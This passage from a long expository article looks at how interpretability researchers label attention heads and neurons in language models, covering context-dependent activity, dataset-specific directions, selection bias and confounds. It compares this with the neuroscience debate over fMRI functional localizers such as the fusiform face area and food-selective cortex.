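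An experimenter who tested this head only on encyclopedia articles would conclude that the model works as well without it. Averaging over a mixed dataset can hide the effect almost as completely. Suppose removing a head raises the loss by 0.20 on code but doesn't change it on prose. If the test set is 95% prose and 5% code, the average rise is 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, which is easy to dismiss as noise.

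Dormancy doesn't count against a head's copying label when the passage has nothing to copy. But if the passage repeats itself and the head stays dormant while other components do the copying, the head's labeled function is not present there.

In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how many attention heads are inactive in 14 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each question in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, they scored every head and zeroed those whose scores passed a threshold for inactivity. They tried 12 scoring methods. With the best of their new methods for each model, they could zero about 12% of heads on average (6% to 21% across models) and keep accuracy within 1% of the original.

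The heads were chosen separately for each input, so the result doesn't mean that a fixed 12% of heads are useless. The average also doesn't show how much the set of chosen heads changed from one question to the next, which is what matters for a label.

The study also found that attention patterns are a poor way to identify inactive heads. When the researchers selected heads by their attention to the first token, they could zero fewer than 5% on average. Selecting heads by the size of their output relative to others in the same layer worked better for most models. A head can appear active because it spreads its attention over several tokens, but still add very little because those tokens all contribute almost nothing.

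In one 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, the two measures gave different results for how inactivity varies with the data. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set each threshold so that 15% of heads counted as inactive. When they measured attention to the first token, the inactive heads were concentrated in late layers on MMLU and in early layers on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical reasoning. The share of inactive heads in each layer was much the same on both datasets when they measured output size instead.

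The shift between layers is weak evidence of real switching. To reach 15% on MMLU, the researchers had to count a head as inactive if it gave the first token just 7.7% of its attention, and many such heads were probably doing something useful. But the stable result doesn't rule out switching, because different heads in the same layer could be inactive on each dataset.

Researchers can detect switching by measuring a head's output and the effect of removing it separately for each relevant kind of text, such as code, prose and dialogue. They should measure only at positions that call for the labeled function. Otherwise, the head may seem to have stopped performing that function when the text just didn't require it.

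### Directions that track a concept in only one dataset

Sometimes a component appears to have a clear function in one dataset and an equally clear but different function in another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found many examples in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels. BERT summarizes each sentence as a vector of 768 numbers, which they called neurons. They read the ten sentences in each collection that gave a neuron its highest values.

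The Quora sentences that most strongly activate neuron 221 are questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, the top sentences describe historical events and begin with a date. In the novels, they describe characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher who had only one of these collections would have found a convincing label. On average, the neurons that Bolukbasi and colleagues examined had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

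Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by distinguishing global concept directions from dataset-level ones. Moving along a global concept direction leads to more sentences about the concept from any starting point, while a dataset-level concept direction works only in the region of activation space that one dataset occupies.

By analogy, someone with only European data might label north "the cold direction", because traveling north there generally leads to colder places. In Australia, traveling north leads to warmer places, so "cold" is a dataset-level label for north. It is closer to a global label for "up", since mountains are colder than the land around them on every continent.

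A collection of text covers only part of a model's activation space. Bolukbasi and colleagues trained a simple classifier that could tell with high accuracy which of the four collections a sentence came from, using only BERT's vectors. Nearby vectors also tend to belong to similar sentences. The sentences in a collection that activate a neuron most strongly may therefore resemble each other because their vectors are close together, even if the neuron has nothing to do with their common topic. The researchers use the term "local concept" for a concept that forms such a cluster but has no direction of its own.

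To look for directions instead of clusters, they sorted each collection's sentences by a neuron's value, split them into five equal groups, and counted how often each common token occurred in each group. A token had a trend if its count rose or fell steadily across all five groups. Within a single collection, 23–30% of neuron–token pairs showed a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a trend in all four collections.

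The drop from about 27% to 1.9% suggests that most of the trends were specific to some collections. But if trends in the four collections were unrelated, only about 0.5% of pairs would show one in all four (0.270 × 0.227 × 0.296 × 0.278). So some global directions probably exist, as Bolukbasi and colleagues also conclude. They are hard to recognize from ten extreme sentences because those sentences may have other things in common.

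The evidence comes from one old model, mainly from its final layer, so the percentages may not apply to current models. The reasoning still applies to them, because any label based on one dataset could describe a direction that has that meaning only in that dataset.

A similar problem may affect some of the newer neuron results. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons, called experts. Neurons in an expert can look very selective on the tokens they receive. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens in two such models with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity came from grouping the tokens. No one has run this check on the Qwen model that Tigges and colleagues studied, and its router depends much less on what the token is.

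Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. The datasets need to differ substantially, since two samples of Wikipedia would occupy much the same region of activation space. It also helps to check, across the full range of activations, whether the concept becomes more common as the activation rises.

### Choosing the highest scorer

Researchers usually score hundreds of heads and label those with the highest scores. Each score depends partly on chance, and the highest scores tend to be ones that chance has raised. The labeled heads will therefore tend to score lower on fresh data, even data of exactly the same kind.

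Take an invented model with 1,000 heads and a test of ten prompts, in which a head passes a prompt if it attends to the right token. Ten heads perform the function and pass 60% of prompts in the long run. The other 990 don't, but pass 20% by accident. The researcher labels every head that passes at least six of the ten prompts. The binomial distribution gives the expected results:

| Type of head | Heads in the model | Heads labeled | Average score on the test | Average score on ten new prompts |
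|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performs the function | 10 | 6.3 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Does not | 990 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 2.0 |

A head without the function has a 0.6% chance of passing six prompts, but there are 990 such heads, so about six pass, which makes half of the labels wrong. The labeled group averages about 6.5 on the test and 4.0 on new prompts, even though the heads are the same and the new prompts are no harder.

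A longer test solves most of this. With 100 prompts and a cut-off of 60, almost none of the 990 heads would pass. About half of the real ones would still fail, so completeness would remain poor.

A head that scores 0.9 on the random-token test is unlikely to have done so by luck, because the test averages over many positions and has a chance level near zero. Luck is a bigger concern when the score comes from a handful of prompts or from noisy ablations. It is also a concern when the researcher labels a fixed number of top heads, because those heads get the label however low their scores are.

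Selection can produce convincing patterns as well as high scores. Bolukbasi and colleagues repeated their exercise with random directions in place of neurons, again reading only the ten highest-scoring sentences. Both annotators saw a pattern in 82% of cases, compared with 80% for real neurons and 14% for ten sentences drawn at random. These patterns came mostly from the clustering of similar sentences rather than from noise. In either case, a pattern in selected examples is weak evidence of a function until we know how often the same selection procedure finds patterns where no special function exists.

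The basic check is to choose components using one set of prompts and report their scores on another. If scores fall on new prompts built from the same template, the original scores were partly luck. If scores hold on those prompts but fall on a new template, the components depend on something specific to the original template.

### A contrast with more than one difference

A probe task compares inputs that call for a function with inputs that don't. If the two sets also differ in some other way, the component may be responding to that difference instead. The score will then recur on new prompts of the same design, so the checks for luck won't reveal the problem.

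The name movers in GPT-2 small got their label from a template in which the correct answer was always a name, so the test didn't show that most of these heads also promote other repeated tokens.

The BERT neuron has the same ambiguity within a single dataset. Its top Wikipedia sentences describe historical events and also open with a date, and Bolukbasi and colleagues say that either could explain the neuron's response. Comparing these sentences with random ones would not help, because random sentences usually lack both properties. A researcher would have to write sentences that have one without the other:

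| | Opens with a date | Has no date |
|---|---|---|
| Historical event | "On 3 May 1808, soldiers shot the rebels." | "Soldiers shot the rebels at dawn." |
| Everyday event | "On 3 May 2019, we painted the fence." | "We painted the fence at dawn." |

If the neuron responds to dates, its value will be high throughout the left column. If it responds to history, its value will be high across the top row. If it responds only when both are present, its value will be high only in the top left corner. A test that compared only the top left corner with the bottom right would give the same result in all three cases. Gao and Gao followed the same principle when they swapped the category names "animal" and "food".

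This design works only for differences that someone has thought of. Cammarata describes a neuron associated with the *Titanic* that seemed to have several unrelated functions. On closer inspection, it was often detecting that "boat" would come next. The analysis tool covered only the preceding text, so it could not show what the examples had in common.

Confounds can also make a label look better confirmed than it is. Tigges and colleagues gave a judge model a written description of each neuron and asked whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text. This comparison is easy because a neuron for Colorado and one for the whole American West would both stand out against random passages. Passages about Utah or Wyoming would be a harder test. Tigges and colleagues also had a model use the descriptions to predict neurons'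 activations token by token. At high activations, replacing the real values with these predictions undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neurons. This is stronger evidence for the descriptions because they must be right about when a neuron fires within a passage, and how strongly.

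## What was the dispute over functional localizers in brain imaging?

Neuroscientists faced several of the same problems twenty years ago. They had begun to find brain regions with a short scan, name them after what the scan tested, and study them in later experiments. Friston, Rotshtein and colleagues argued in *A critique of functional localizers* (*NeuroImage*, 2006) that these scans can be unnecessary and sometimes give a biased picture of how the brain is organized. Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher defended the practice in the same issue, in *Divide and conquer*, and two of the critics, Friston and Henson, replied in *Commentary on: Divide and conquer* (2006).

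### How a localizer works

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures brain activity indirectly. Active neurons draw in oxygen-rich blood, and the scanner detects the change a few seconds later. The scan divides the brain into tens of thousands of small blocks called voxels, often about 3 mm on a side, and the signal from each voxel is an average over hundreds of thousands of neurons. The signal is noisy and has no absolute scale, so researchers compare one condition with another.

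A functional localizer is a comparison of this kind that takes only a few minutes. The best-known one finds the fusiform face area (FFA), which lies in a ridge on the underside of the brain called the fusiform gyrus. Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997), in *The fusiform face area*, found that part of this ridge was significantly more active in 12 of 15 people when they looked at faces than when they looked at objects. The method has three steps:

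1. A person in the scanner looks at alternating blocks of faces and objects. EvLab's *FAQ*, a guide from a laboratory at MIT, gives 16 to 24 seconds as a typical block and recommends as few conditions as possible.
2. The researcher marks the voxels near the fusiform gyrus that respond more to faces in that person. The marked voxels are a functional region of interest (fROI).
3. The researcher measures the fROI's response in a new experiment, usually by averaging over its voxels.

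Saxe and colleagues illustrate the method with the parahippocampal place area, which responds more to scenes than to faces or single objects. The scenes in that comparison included furnished rooms, so the region might have been responding to several objects at once. The researchers located the region and then measured its response to furnished rooms, the same rooms empty, and the furniture without a room. It responded as strongly to empty rooms as to furnished ones, which suggested that it responds to spatial layout. Here the localizer gave the region a provisional label, which the later experiment made more precise.

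By 2006, some reviewers expected every study of such regions to include a localizer. Friston and Henson describe how a journal rejected one of Friston's papers after a reviewer called the region-of-interest approach "now standard in the field". They accepted choosing voxels by their function, but wanted researchers to build the localizing comparison into the main experiment and use it to narrow the search, instead of running a separate scan and averaging over the voxels it marked.

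### Location and statistical power

Defenders of localizers argued mainly that the same functional region sits in different places in different people. They compared it to the Gulf Stream, which can leave the American coast as much as a hundred kilometers north or south of its usual position, so oceanographers have to find the current before they sample it. The regions still don't line up after researchers stretch each brain to fit a standard template. In one comparison that Saxe and colleagues present, an FFA marked from the group average responded less to faces than one marked in each person and tended to respond more to everything else, evidently because it included some neighboring regions.

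Friston and Henson accept that brains differ but deny that this requires a separate localizer. A researcher can analyze each brain without a template and report where the strongest response lies. They also point out that a localizer can hide an interesting difference. If some people use one region for a task and others use another, both regions get the same name.

Localizing a region in each person helps only if the scan marks much the same voxels each time. Saxe and colleagues cite evidence that fROIs are strikingly consistent. Duncan, Pattamadilok and colleagues (2009), in *Consistency and variability in functional localisers*, object that this evidence concerned only the peak, the single most responsive voxel. They scanned 45 people twice in one session with localizers for written words and for objects, and calculated:

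overlap = 2 × voxels marked in both scans ÷ (voxels marked in the first + voxels marked in the second)

Duncan and colleagues found an overlap of roughly 0.6 between scans with their most lenient threshold, meaning that if each scan marked 100 voxels, about 60 were the same. They had expected strict thresholds to pick out a stable core, but with their strictest threshold the overlap fell to about 0.2, and they could find no word region in 8 people and no object region in 18. Limited data may partly explain this, since researchers who map the early visual areas often scan for an hour or more and get much more stable results. A name like "word area" could therefore refer to substantially different tissue in the same person from one short scan to the next.

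The second argument for localizers was statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect that exists. If a researcher tests 30,000 voxels at the usual 5% level, about 1,500 will pass by chance even if there is no effect. The simplest correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about 0.000002 that small real effects will rarely pass. Testing only three regions chosen in advance raises the threshold to about 0.017. Saxe and colleagues describe a region that responds to pictures of bodies, and slightly more to body parts seen from another person's viewpoint. A whole-brain analysis of 12 people did not detect this difference, but two laboratories found it with localizers.

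Friston and Henson call the claim that localizers give more statistical power "nonsense." They are right that the gain comes from testing fewer places, and that a researcher can do this without a separate scan or averaging, by confining an ordinary voxel-by-voxel analysis to a small area. But the researcher still has to choose that area, and a localizer is a reasonable way to do so.

### The rest of the brain and mixed tissue

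A researcher who measures only the FFA can't tell whether an effect is specific to that region. The same small effect might occur throughout the brain, spill over from a stronger response in a neighboring region, or reflect signals from another region. Saxe and colleagues acknowledge all three possibilities and recommend combining several fROIs or adding a whole-brain analysis, which they say researchers already do.

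Friston and Henson object that the usual comparison of faces with objects also picks out regions in the occipital and superior temporal cortex, yet a non-expert will typically say that the brain processes faces in the fusiform face area (FFA). Kanwisher and Yovel (2006), in *The Fusiform Face Area*, partly support this complaint. They count three face-selective regions and say that researchers have studied the FFA most thoroughly because it is the most robust of them. The region that is easiest to find may not be the only one that processes faces, so this history is a reason for caution about claims to have found every component involved in a function.

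The critics also objected to averaging over a region whose parts may respond differently. If half of the voxels in an fROI respond only to faces, at a strength of 2.0, and the other half only to bodies, also at 2.0, the region's average is 1.0 for each, and it looks like a single area that responds equally to faces and bodies. Saxe and colleagues reply that researchers don't have to assume a region is uniform and can test whether it is. They add that a single voxel is already an average over many neurons.

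Several studies had found that the fusiform face area (FFA) responded strongly to headless bodies, which seemed to undermine its name. Kanwisher and Yovel describe a finer scan, with voxels about one-ninth of the usual volume, that separated two adjacent regions. One responded to faces but not bodies, and the other to bodies but not faces. The critics were right that an average over mixed tissue can mislead, but here the finer measurement strengthened the case for the original label.

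### Using the same data twice

Saxe and colleagues call a common mistake "voxel-sniffing." A researcher predicts that a region will respond more in one task than in another, searches the area for the voxel with the largest difference, and presents that voxel's response as evidence. Chance inflates the result, just as it inflates the scores of attention heads chosen for doing well on ten prompts. A separate localizer avoids this problem because chance fluctuations in the localizer scan won't recur in the new data.

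The critics instead proposed a factorial design, which tests every combination of two or more factors in one experiment. For example, people might see faces and objects in each of two tasks, which makes four conditions. The researcher selects voxels by the overall difference in response between faces and objects, then tests whether the task changes the overall response in those voxels and whether it changes the difference between faces and objects (the interaction).

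Saxe and colleagues object that selection would still bias the estimate of the face–object gap. Friston and Henson answer that nobody would search for an effect only in voxels chosen by that same effect, and that the selection does not bias the other effects. Each side is right about a different quantity. Suppose the true gap is 1.0 in one task and 0.1 in the other, and chance makes the selected voxels look 0.2 more face-selective than they are. If the noise is equal in all conditions, the measured gaps will tend to be 1.2 and 0.3. The difference between them is still 0.9, so the interaction is unbiased, but both gaps are too large. Measuring how selective a region is therefore requires data that were not used to select the voxels.

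The two sides also disagreed about efficiency. Defenders of localizers say a full factorial design uses scanner time on combinations of conditions that nobody cares about, leaving less for the important ones. Friston and Henson say analyzing all the data together gives a better estimate of the noise and is more efficient than splitting the data in two. Circular selection remained a problem after the exchange. Hanson and Bunzl's volume *Foundational issues in human brain mapping* (2010) includes all three papers and later chapters on the same error.

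### Selectivity that depends on the task

Friston and Henson's most important objection is that a separate localizer assumes a region's selectivity is "context-independent". The FFA may respond most strongly to faces while people look for repeated pictures, a common localizer task, but they may do a different task in the main experiment. If the region's selectivity changes with the task, the localizer's label may not apply in the main experiment.

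Here is an example with invented responses for one region:

| | Faces | Objects | Selectivity (faces − objects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A: spot repeated pictures | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Task B: judge the color of the frame | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

A localizer that uses only task A measures only the top row. It correctly shows that the region prefers faces in that task, but it can't show that the preference almost disappears in task B. The interaction is 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9, and calculating it requires all four numbers. Averaging over the tasks wouldn't help, because the average selectivity of 0.55 is far from the value in either task.

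The main experiment may not reveal the problem either. Suppose the researcher is interested in emotion, regards the region's preference for faces as settled, and so shows only happy and sad faces in task B. The researcher now has three of the four numbers, which are 2.0 for faces and 1.0 for objects in the localizer, and 1.2 for faces in task B. The drop in the response to faces has at least two possible explanations. If objects in task B would have evoked 0.2, selectivity is still 1.0 and the region is less active overall. If they would have evoked 1.1, selectivity is nearly gone. The researcher can't tell which is true from the three measured numbers, because they are the same in both cases.

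Friston and colleagues therefore describe localizers as data from cells removed from an implicit factorial design. In this example, the missing cell is objects in task B. The same gap can also make a researcher overlook a region. If another area responds more to faces than to objects only in task B, a localizer that uses task A won't mark it, and a researcher who examines only marked regions will miss it.

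Saxe and colleagues agree that a factorial design is the best choice when interactions matter to the theory, but not that every experiment needs one. They point to other good designs, such as varying one factor in small steps. In their example of the place area, the second experiment included furnished rooms and objects again, which partly solves the problem. Repeating the original comparison among the new conditions shows whether the region's preference still holds in the new experiment. In the example above, this means showing objects in task B, which fills the missing cell. A separate localizer does little harm if the researcher takes this step, but it is risky to assume that the scan has settled the region's function for every later task.

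How much the objection matters for a given region depends on evidence from several contexts. For the FFA, the evidence available in 2006 was fairly good. In the original work, the FFA responded much more to faces than to houses or hands, even when people had to spot repeats. Kanwisher and Yovel describe a stricter test in which people judged whether two faces, or two houses, were the same. The pairs differed either in their parts or in the spacing between the parts, and the researchers adjusted the pictures until both kinds were equally hard to tell apart. The FFA still responded about three times as strongly to faces as to houses. This makes it unlikely that task difficulty explains the preference for faces, but a few laboratory tasks can't establish that the preference holds everywhere.

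Other results did depend on context. McCarthy and colleagues (1997), in *Face-Specific Processing in the Human Fusiform Gyrus*, showed people faces in a changing montage of other pictures. The faces activated fusiform regions on both sides of the brain when they appeared among pictures of nonobjects, but only a small region on the right when they appeared among common objects. The regions that a face localizer marks therefore depend partly on the pictures it compares faces with.

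The task also mattered in a study of car and bird experts. People who were better at recognizing cars or birds had stronger FFA responses to them when judging where the pictures were, but not when telling the cars or birds apart. Kanwisher and Yovel suggest that experts pay more attention to their favorite objects, and that a task about the objects' identity makes everybody attend to them. A localizer with only one task would not have revealed this difference between tasks.

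### The argument over names

The study of experts was part of a larger disagreement about what the FFA does. Some researchers think the region is specialized for faces. Others hold the expertise account, which says that it helps people distinguish similar members of any category they know very well, including faces, on which nearly everyone is an expert. *The Quest for the FFA led to the Expertise Account* (Gauthier, 2017) still defended this account two decades after the region was named. Kanwisher and Yovel argue against it that expertise effects are small and inconsistent across studies, and that the FFA responds at least twice as strongly to faces as to any object of expertise. If the expertise account is right, the localizer finds a real region, but the word "face" describes only the region's most common use.

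Saxe and colleagues concede that a premature name can cause lasting trouble. Misleading names for parts of the bird brain caused so much confusion that researchers held conferences about them. But they argue that "a name is a tool, not a conclusion" and should encourage further research on what the region does. Without a name, researchers would have to keep repeating phrases like "the part of the fusiform gyrus that responds more to faces than to objects". An anatomical name such as "the fusiform gyrus" is no less misleading, because it covers far more tissue than the localizer marked. They also don't think a name requires a sharp boundary, since people talk about Mount Fuji without agreeing on where it ends.

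Friston and Henson respond that researchers had already come to treat the FFA as an entity in its own right, neglecting other face-selective regions. The defenders' advice works for specialists who remember how the localizer defined the region, but it helps less with people who know only the name and will naturally take "face area" to describe what the region does.

### What carries over to networks

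Brains and neural networks differ in ways that affect most of these arguments:

| | Brain in a scanner | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Location of a part | Varies between people | Fixed within a model |
| Measurement | Noisy averages over many neurons | Exact values for every component |
| Running the same input again | Noise and practice can change the result | Gives essentially the same result |
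| Removing a part | Depends mostly on injuries, which are rarely precise | Possible for any component or combination |
| Adding conditions | Uses up scanner time | Usually cheap |

The defenders' main reason for localizers doesn't apply within a single model. Head 9.9 of GPT-2 small is in the same place for every input, so nobody needs a probe task to find it again. A localizer is useful for comparing models, for example to look for a counterpart of head 9.9 in Pythia. A head's function can also change during training, even though its location stays fixed.

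The practical case for functional names is also weaker in interpretability. Brain researchers have no short, neutral name for the FFA, but interpretability researchers can report a result about "head 9.9", a precise name that doesn't imply the head's function is known. They still need functional names for groups of heads and for comparisons between models.

Friston and Henson argue that localizers are a holdover from recording with single electrodes, when researchers had to choose where to measure, whereas a scanner covers the whole brain. They suspected that functional regions of interest (fROIs) would disappear in the following years because the questions they are used to study are too limited. That prediction was wrong. In 2009, Duncan and colleagues still expected localizers to become more important, and researchers have since applied them to language models. Measuring everything also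 doesn't ensure a complete list of labeled components. Gao and Gao could measure every head in Qwen3-4B, but they found 110 of the relevant ones only after changing the task.

Statistical power is a smaller problem in networks than in brain imaging because researchers can usually run more text, although rare functions may still provide few examples. Circular selection is the same problem in both, but network researchers can easily avoid it by testing on fresh prompts. Mixed tissue has only a loose equivalent in networks. A finer brain scan showed that an apparent response to both faces and bodies came from two separate regions. But a head that both copies digits and completes web links is a single unit, so its two functions aren't an artifact of blurred measurement. Researchers can try to separate the functions with learned features or by sorting the inputs.

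Researchers can also test whether a component is necessary much better in a network than in a brain. fMRI can show that a region is active during a task, but not that the person needs it for the task. For faces, the evidence of necessity comes from other methods. Kanwisher and Yovel describe patients who lost the ability to recognize faces but had no discernible trouble with objects, and experiments in which electrical stimulation briefly stopped people from identifying faces. Brain injuries are usually larger than a functional region, so they seldom isolate one. In a network, a researcher can ablate one head, restore it, and ablate another on the same text.

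The objection about context applies fully to neural networks. A test on repeated random tokens is like a localizer that uses only task A. For an induction head, the matching two-by-two design compares repeated and unrepeated text, using both random tokens and ordinary prose. Adler and colleagues covered the prose half for GPT-2 small by taking measurements on unrepeated and repeated web text. Running all four conditions takes little extra effort. Adding ablation as a third factor gives eight conditions, which would show whether removing the head does more damage when text repeats, and whether this holds equally for prose and random tokens.

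## Did brain regions named by localizers keep their function under natural stimuli?

Critics in 2006 worried that a localizer's label might not apply outside the task that produced it. Researchers have since scanned people while they watched films, listened to stories and looked at thousands of photographs, and the face area and the language network have largely kept their labels. However, many of these studies checked only whether a film picks out the same region as a localizer, which is easier to show than that the region does the same job.

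### Films find the same place

Steeby, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Naturalistic movie viewing is an effective functional localizer*, compared two ways of finding the fusiform face area (FFA) in 48 adolescents, half of them autistic. They used a standard localizer, which showed blocks of faces and houses in 3.9-minute runs, and *Partly Cloudy*, a 5.4-minute animated Pixar film. For the 41 adolescents with enough data, they estimated the peak (the most face-selective voxel) from three further localizer runs. The peak found with the film was about as close to this estimate as the peak found with a single localizer run.

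The film did worse when the researchers measured how strongly the selected voxels preferred faces to houses. They took the 200 voxels in each hemisphere that each method ranked highest and tested them in a separate localizer run. The voxels chosen with the film had a significantly weaker preference for faces, no stronger than that of a small sphere drawn around the FFA's typical location in earlier studies.

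*Using child‐friendly movie stimuli* (Kamps, Richardson and colleagues, 2022) had already found a similar gap with the same film. The study's 122 children, aged 3 to 12, saw only the film, so the comparison with a localizer comes from 13 adults. In the face area, voxels chosen with the film were more face-selective than a region based on other people's brains, but much less so than voxels chosen with a localizer of similar length. The effect sizes were 0.46 and 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1 (partial eta squared).

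Brain activity recorded during a film can also predict a person's localizer map without a localizer scan of that person. In *Cross-movie prediction of individualized functional topography*, Jiahui, Feilong and colleagues (2023) aligned people's brains by comparing which areas were active together during a film, then used other people's localizer results to predict each person's map. Across four datasets, they predicted maps for faces, bodies, scenes and objects. The predicted maps matched each person's own localizer maps about as well as the localizer's reliability allowed, even when the people had watched different films.

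None of these results shows that faces drive the face area during a film. Jiahui and colleagues used the films only to align brains, and all the face responses in their maps came from a localizer. Steeby and colleagues compared "face" moments in the film with the rest, but earlier work had selected those moments because face areas responded to them. If the face area really responded to any moving character, with or without a visible face, this method would still have found the right voxels, so agreement on location doesn't show that the label is correct.

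*Partly Cloudy* is also a poor film for separating faces from other objects, because it shows few objects without faces. Kamps and colleagues found that activity in the FFA and in a nearby object region rose and fell together for most of the film.

### Faces on screen

To test a region's function, researchers need a record of what was on screen that doesn't depend on how the brain responded. In *Neuroscout, a unified platform for generalizable and reproducible fMRI research*, de la Vega, Rocca and colleagues (2022) used software to label the contents of films and television episodes that people had watched in scanners. Buildings activated the parahippocampal place area, and written text activated an area associated with reading, as expected. But across 17 datasets, the presence of faces did not detectably activate the fusiform face area (FFA).

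The researchers suspected that speech was hiding the effect, since people on screen are often talking and speech strongly affects brain activity. The correlation between faces and speech ranged from −0.55 to 0.57 across the datasets. When they controlled for speech, a response to faces appeared in the right FFA, with a peak 5.70 standard errors above zero. They then controlled for how long each character's face had already been on screen, because responses weaken as a face becomes familiar, and the peak rose to 7.35.

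These results support the label, but less strongly than a planned test would have. The researchers added the controls after the simple analysis failed, and earlier work had made them confident that the response existed. Both controls are reasonable, but someone who expected no response might have stopped at the first analysis. Even with the controls, faces also activated areas outside the FFA.

Two features of the films occurred together, which probably explains the result of the first analysis. A researcher who relied on that analysis alone would have concluded that the label fails in films. Features can occur together in other natural data too, and lead to the same mistake.

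### Screening millions of images

A localizer compares faces with only a few other categories, so an untested kind of image might activate the face area more than faces do. Nobody can scan a person looking at millions of pictures, so in *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity*, Ratan Murty, Bashivan and colleagues (2021) built models that predict how strongly each region would respond to a picture.

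1. They scanned four people for about ten hours each. Every person saw 185 natural images at least 20 times.
2. They ran the same images through an artificial network trained to recognize objects, and fitted a weighted sum of its internal features to the average response of each region.
3. They checked the predictions on images left out of the fitting. For people whose data the model had not used either, the average correlation between predicted and measured responses was about 0.82.
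4. They ran about 3.5 million images through the models and looked at the ones with the highest predicted responses.

The top 5,000 images for the face area all showed faces, those for the place area all showed places, and those for the body area all showed bodies. The researchers then sampled 200 images from the top 100,000 for each region and again found no exceptions. When they removed the collection of face photographs and repeated the search for the face area, the model still selected only images with faces, which came from collections meant for other objects and for places.

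Choosing the regions with a localizer did not guarantee this outcome. The researchers also used a localizer to pick "face units" in AlexNet, an older image-recognition network, and put those units through the same screening of millions of images. But 85% of the units' top images did not show faces, whereas the brain region did prefer faces in this screening.

The main weakness is that nobody scanned people looking at the top images. The search would also have missed any unusual picture that activates the real face area but for which the model predicts a weak response. The models learned from only 185 photographs, and Ratan Murty and colleagues doubt that the models would work on line drawings or on faces that people recognize only from context.

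Kamps and colleagues provide a partial check by running the face and place models on each frame of *Partly Cloudy*. The face model's predictions correlated at 0.31 with activity in adults' face areas and at −0.40 with activity in their place areas. The place model's predictions correlated at 0.39 with activity in the place areas and not significantly with activity in the face areas. Activity in each region therefore tracked the kind of content the region is named for, although each model accounted for only about 10–15% of the variation in its own region.

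The screening also tested only whether the FFA's highest responses were exclusive to faces. Moderate responses to other things would not count against the label, even though they would make the FFA's activity a less reliable sign that a person is seeing a face.

### Labels that are correct but coarse

Even a correct label can be a poor guide to how a region's responses vary within its preferred category. Ratan Murty and colleagues asked professors who had published extensively on these regions to predict the response to each of the 185 images. The experts' predictions had an average correlation of 0.77 with the measured responses, nearly as high as the models'. But most of the experts' accuracy came from knowing each region's preferred category. Within that category, such as among face images for the face area, their correlation was only 0.17, compared with 0.50 for the models.

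Researchers had earlier found a similar problem in single neurons. Neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) respond to edges at particular angles, and researchers traditionally studied them with gratings, which are patterns of parallel stripes. David, Vinje and Gallant (2004), in *Natural stimulus statistics alter the receptive field structure of V1 neurons*, recorded from these neurons in awake macaques. They fitted one model to responses to gratings and another to responses to stimuli that resembled natural vision. The second model predicted responses to new natural stimuli more than twice as accurately on average. The two models differed mainly in what suppressed a neuron rather than in what excited it. A label such as "responds to vertical edges" could therefore correctly describe what excites a neuron but be of little help in predicting how it behaves in a crowded scene.

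A label can also name the input a region prefers without describing what the region computes. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters* (2026) trained networks to reproduce the responses of several visual areas, leaving each area's preferred category out of the training images. Most of the models still preferred the missing category. A model could evidently learn to prefer faces from images without faces, so the features it relies on must also occur in other things. If the brain works the same way, the face area may apply a more general filter that faces match best.

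### The food region that localizers missed

Natural images also revealed a preference for food, which the standard localizers could not have found because they didn't include food as a category. Khosla, Ratan Murty and Kanwisher (2022), in *A Highly Selective Response to Food in Human Visual Cortex*, analyzed the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which eight people each looked at 9,000 to 10,000 photographs in a scanner. They searched for the main patterns of response without deciding in advance what the patterns should be, and found the known preferences for faces, places, bodies and words, along with an unexpected one for food.

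In *Selectivity for food in human ventral visual cortex*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2023) labeled 1,000 of the photographs by hand and found two strips of food-selective cortex, one on each side of the FFA. Among photographs they had not used to find the strips, the ten that activated the strips most strongly in each person were overwhelmingly pictures of food.

A third team reached a similar conclusion, but all three teams studied the same eight people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Jain and colleagues therefore built a food localizer from 82 gray pictures of food on scrambled backgrounds and scanned four new people. All four had food-selective cortex next to the FFA. Using gray pictures also ruled out color as the explanation, a serious possibility because food photographs tend to be colorful.

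The food-selective strips vary in position from person to person more than the face and place areas do, so averaging over people blurs them. An earlier study that relied on averages had concluded that food and faces activate the same part of the fusiform gyrus, but Jain and colleagues found almost no overlap within individuals. Kanwisher told MIT News that looking only for expected categories can also limit what researchers find.

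The region seems real, but it may not be specific to food. Ritchie, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Graspable foods and tools elicit similar responses in visual cortex*, suggest that it may respond to things people pick up and use. They showed about 20 people pictures of graspable foods, tools, other objects and animals. The voxels that preferred foods to animals and those that preferred tools to animals overlapped by 43% on average in a tool-selective area on the side of the brain, and by 36% on the underside, where the food strips lie.

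The overlap on the underside is weak evidence for graspability. Other objects also produced a strong response there when compared with animals, so the overlap could reflect a preference for things that aren't animals. The tool-selective voxels in that area also responded less to food than to every kind of tool or object in the study. But the food localizer compared food only with faces, bodies, houses and words, so it can't rule out a preference for graspable things either. A better test would compare foods that people pick up with foods they don't, such as soup, and do the same for other objects.

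### The language network across tasks and stories

The language localizer picks out several brain regions, mostly in the left hemisphere, by comparing reading sentences with reading lists of pronounceable nonwords. Lipkin, Tuckute and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic atlas for the language network based on precision fMRI data*, combined data from 806 adults who had completed one of ten versions of the localizer. They note that a very similar network emerges from scans of people at rest, based on which areas are active together.

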